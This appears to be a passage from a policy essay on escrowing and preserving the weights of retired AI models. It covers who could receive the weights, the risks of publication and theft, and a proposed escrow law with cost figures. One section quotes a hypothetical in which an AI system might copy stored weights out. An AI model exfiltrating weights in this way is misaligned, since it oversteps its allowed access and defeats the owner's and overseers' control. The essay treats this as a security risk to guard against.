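The case for releasing the weights is strongest when the provider is insolvent and can no longer serve its customers. Even then, the escrow agent should wait to see whether a buyer will continue the service. If nobody will, a temporary host could give customers time to move. Start-ups seem more likely to disappear than large providers, but they often build on models they don't own. The maker of the Moxie robot, for example, could have put its own server software in escrow, but not the OpenAI models that generated the robot's replies.

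If every retirement by a solvent provider released the weights to a competing host, the provider would in effect have to license its model to a rival whenever it stopped selling it. That would amount to a continued-access obligation, with the same costs and the added risk of another company holding the weights. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for such a release in its contract, but a general law would need a stronger reason than convenience. The need to repeat published research might be one, because researchers would need only a few hours of use and would not have to receive the weights.

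A court might order access so that an expert can test a model. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, for example, may want to know how the version their relatives used responds to the same messages. The expert could run the test on the provider's or the agent's computers, so the families would not need the weights. ICANN's rules include a useful safeguard for such cases. An escrow agent that receives a court order for a registry's data must normally tell the registry and ICANN, and give them time to challenge the order.

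A temporary government order should not trigger the release of escrowed weights to customers. LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* reports that a US order took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, but Anthropic's retirement list now shows both as active. If the order had triggered the release of their weights, Anthropic could not have got them back when service resumed.

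### Who should receive it?

| Recipient | Benefit | Main problem | When release might make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They no longer depend on any provider | Few have the hardware, and every copy can leak | Small models, or a large customer's negotiated contract |
| A licensed host | People can use the model without special equipment | Someone must pay the host and check its security | After insolvency |
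| Researchers | They can repeat experiments and study failures | A downloaded copy may leak | After retirement, using the host's computers |
| The public | Anyone can preserve, study or run the model | Nobody can recall it | With the owner's consent and after a safety review |

Giving the weights only to researchers may not keep them private. In February 2023 Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Researchers can repeat an experiment without a copy of the weights, since they only need to send the model prompts and collect its answers. The smaller number who study the model's inner workings need closer access, but they could get it under supervision on the host's machines.

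A licensed host would also solve the hardware problem. Its licence could allow it to answer requests but forbid it from copying the weights for other purposes or using them to train a competing model. The host should have to run the original safety filters or better ones, particularly if it takes over a companion app whose staff have gone.

### Publishing an old model

Some companies have published the weights of models they had replaced. In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2, which had been one of its main products a year earlier. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and xAI says running the model requires eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who used Grok 2 through an app can't run it themselves.

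A few #keep4o campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, and others made similar requests after Anthropic's announcement. Mowshowitz quotes Pliny the Liberator, known for breaking AI safeguards, as saying publication would be best for long-term safety. Mowshowitz considers the request unreasonable because the weights contain valuable trade secrets. Janus, who campaigns to preserve old models, also accepts that companies have good reason to refuse, and suggests that a trusted third party could run the models instead.

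Secrecy matters even after a company fails, because its model weights may be among the few assets it can sell to repay creditors. Publishing the weights would destroy much of their value, but a confidential deposit should preserve it if the escrow agent and any host keep the weights secret.

The strongest objection to publication is that nobody can reverse it. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, other people had downloaded it, and copies continued to circulate. Users of a published model can also remove its filters and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

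Publishing GPT-4o would probably help criminals little, since they can already download more capable models. I am more concerned about vulnerable users. Anyone could sell GPT-4o as a companion without sending suicidal users to a safer model, and OpenAI could not stop them even if a court later found the model defective. OpenAI might still decide that the benefits outweighed these risks, but a law should not force it to make that decision on a fixed retirement date.

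### Could someone steal the deposit?

Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and for some models keeping even one copy may be too risky. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic releases a model and then discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out. He argues that the company should then be free to destroy the weights, and that it should not have promised to keep every model.

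A preservation law could meet this objection by letting providers delete exceptionally dangerous models. Providers should need a regulator's approval, because the model might be evidence in a lawsuit. Most retired models would not qualify, since their providers sold access to them until retirement. Their weights would still need strong protection in escrow, because stolen weights are more dangerous than access through a provider, who can filter requests and ban users.

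The provider could encrypt the deposit and divide the key between the escrow agent and a regulator. A thief who broke into the agent's computers could not read the file without the regulator's part of the key. The agent could also keep the file offline, since it would rarely need it. These measures would not remove the risk of theft, especially once a host started running the model, but an encrypted file kept offline is much easier to protect than a model in daily use.

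### What a limited escrow rule could require

A law could require larger providers to preserve each widely used model, with everything needed to run it, for ten years after retirement. An auditor would confirm that the stored model was genuine, and the provider would regularly publish proof that it still had the file. The provider would also place an encrypted copy with an escrow agent, which would release it to a licensed host only if the provider failed and no buyer continued the service. Researchers could apply to use preserved models under supervision and would pay for the computing time.

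Smaller companies whose users would be stranded by a sudden closure could join the scheme by posting a financial guarantee. Suppose a companion-app company with its own model and 10,000 users goes bankrupt. Running two copies of the model on 16 chips for 90 days, at $2.82 per chip-hour, would cost about $97,000, or just under $10 per user, not counting the host's staff. The company could build up that guarantee by setting aside less than a dollar per user each month for a year. Its users would then have three months to save their conversations and find an alternative, even though the company could no longer give them notice.
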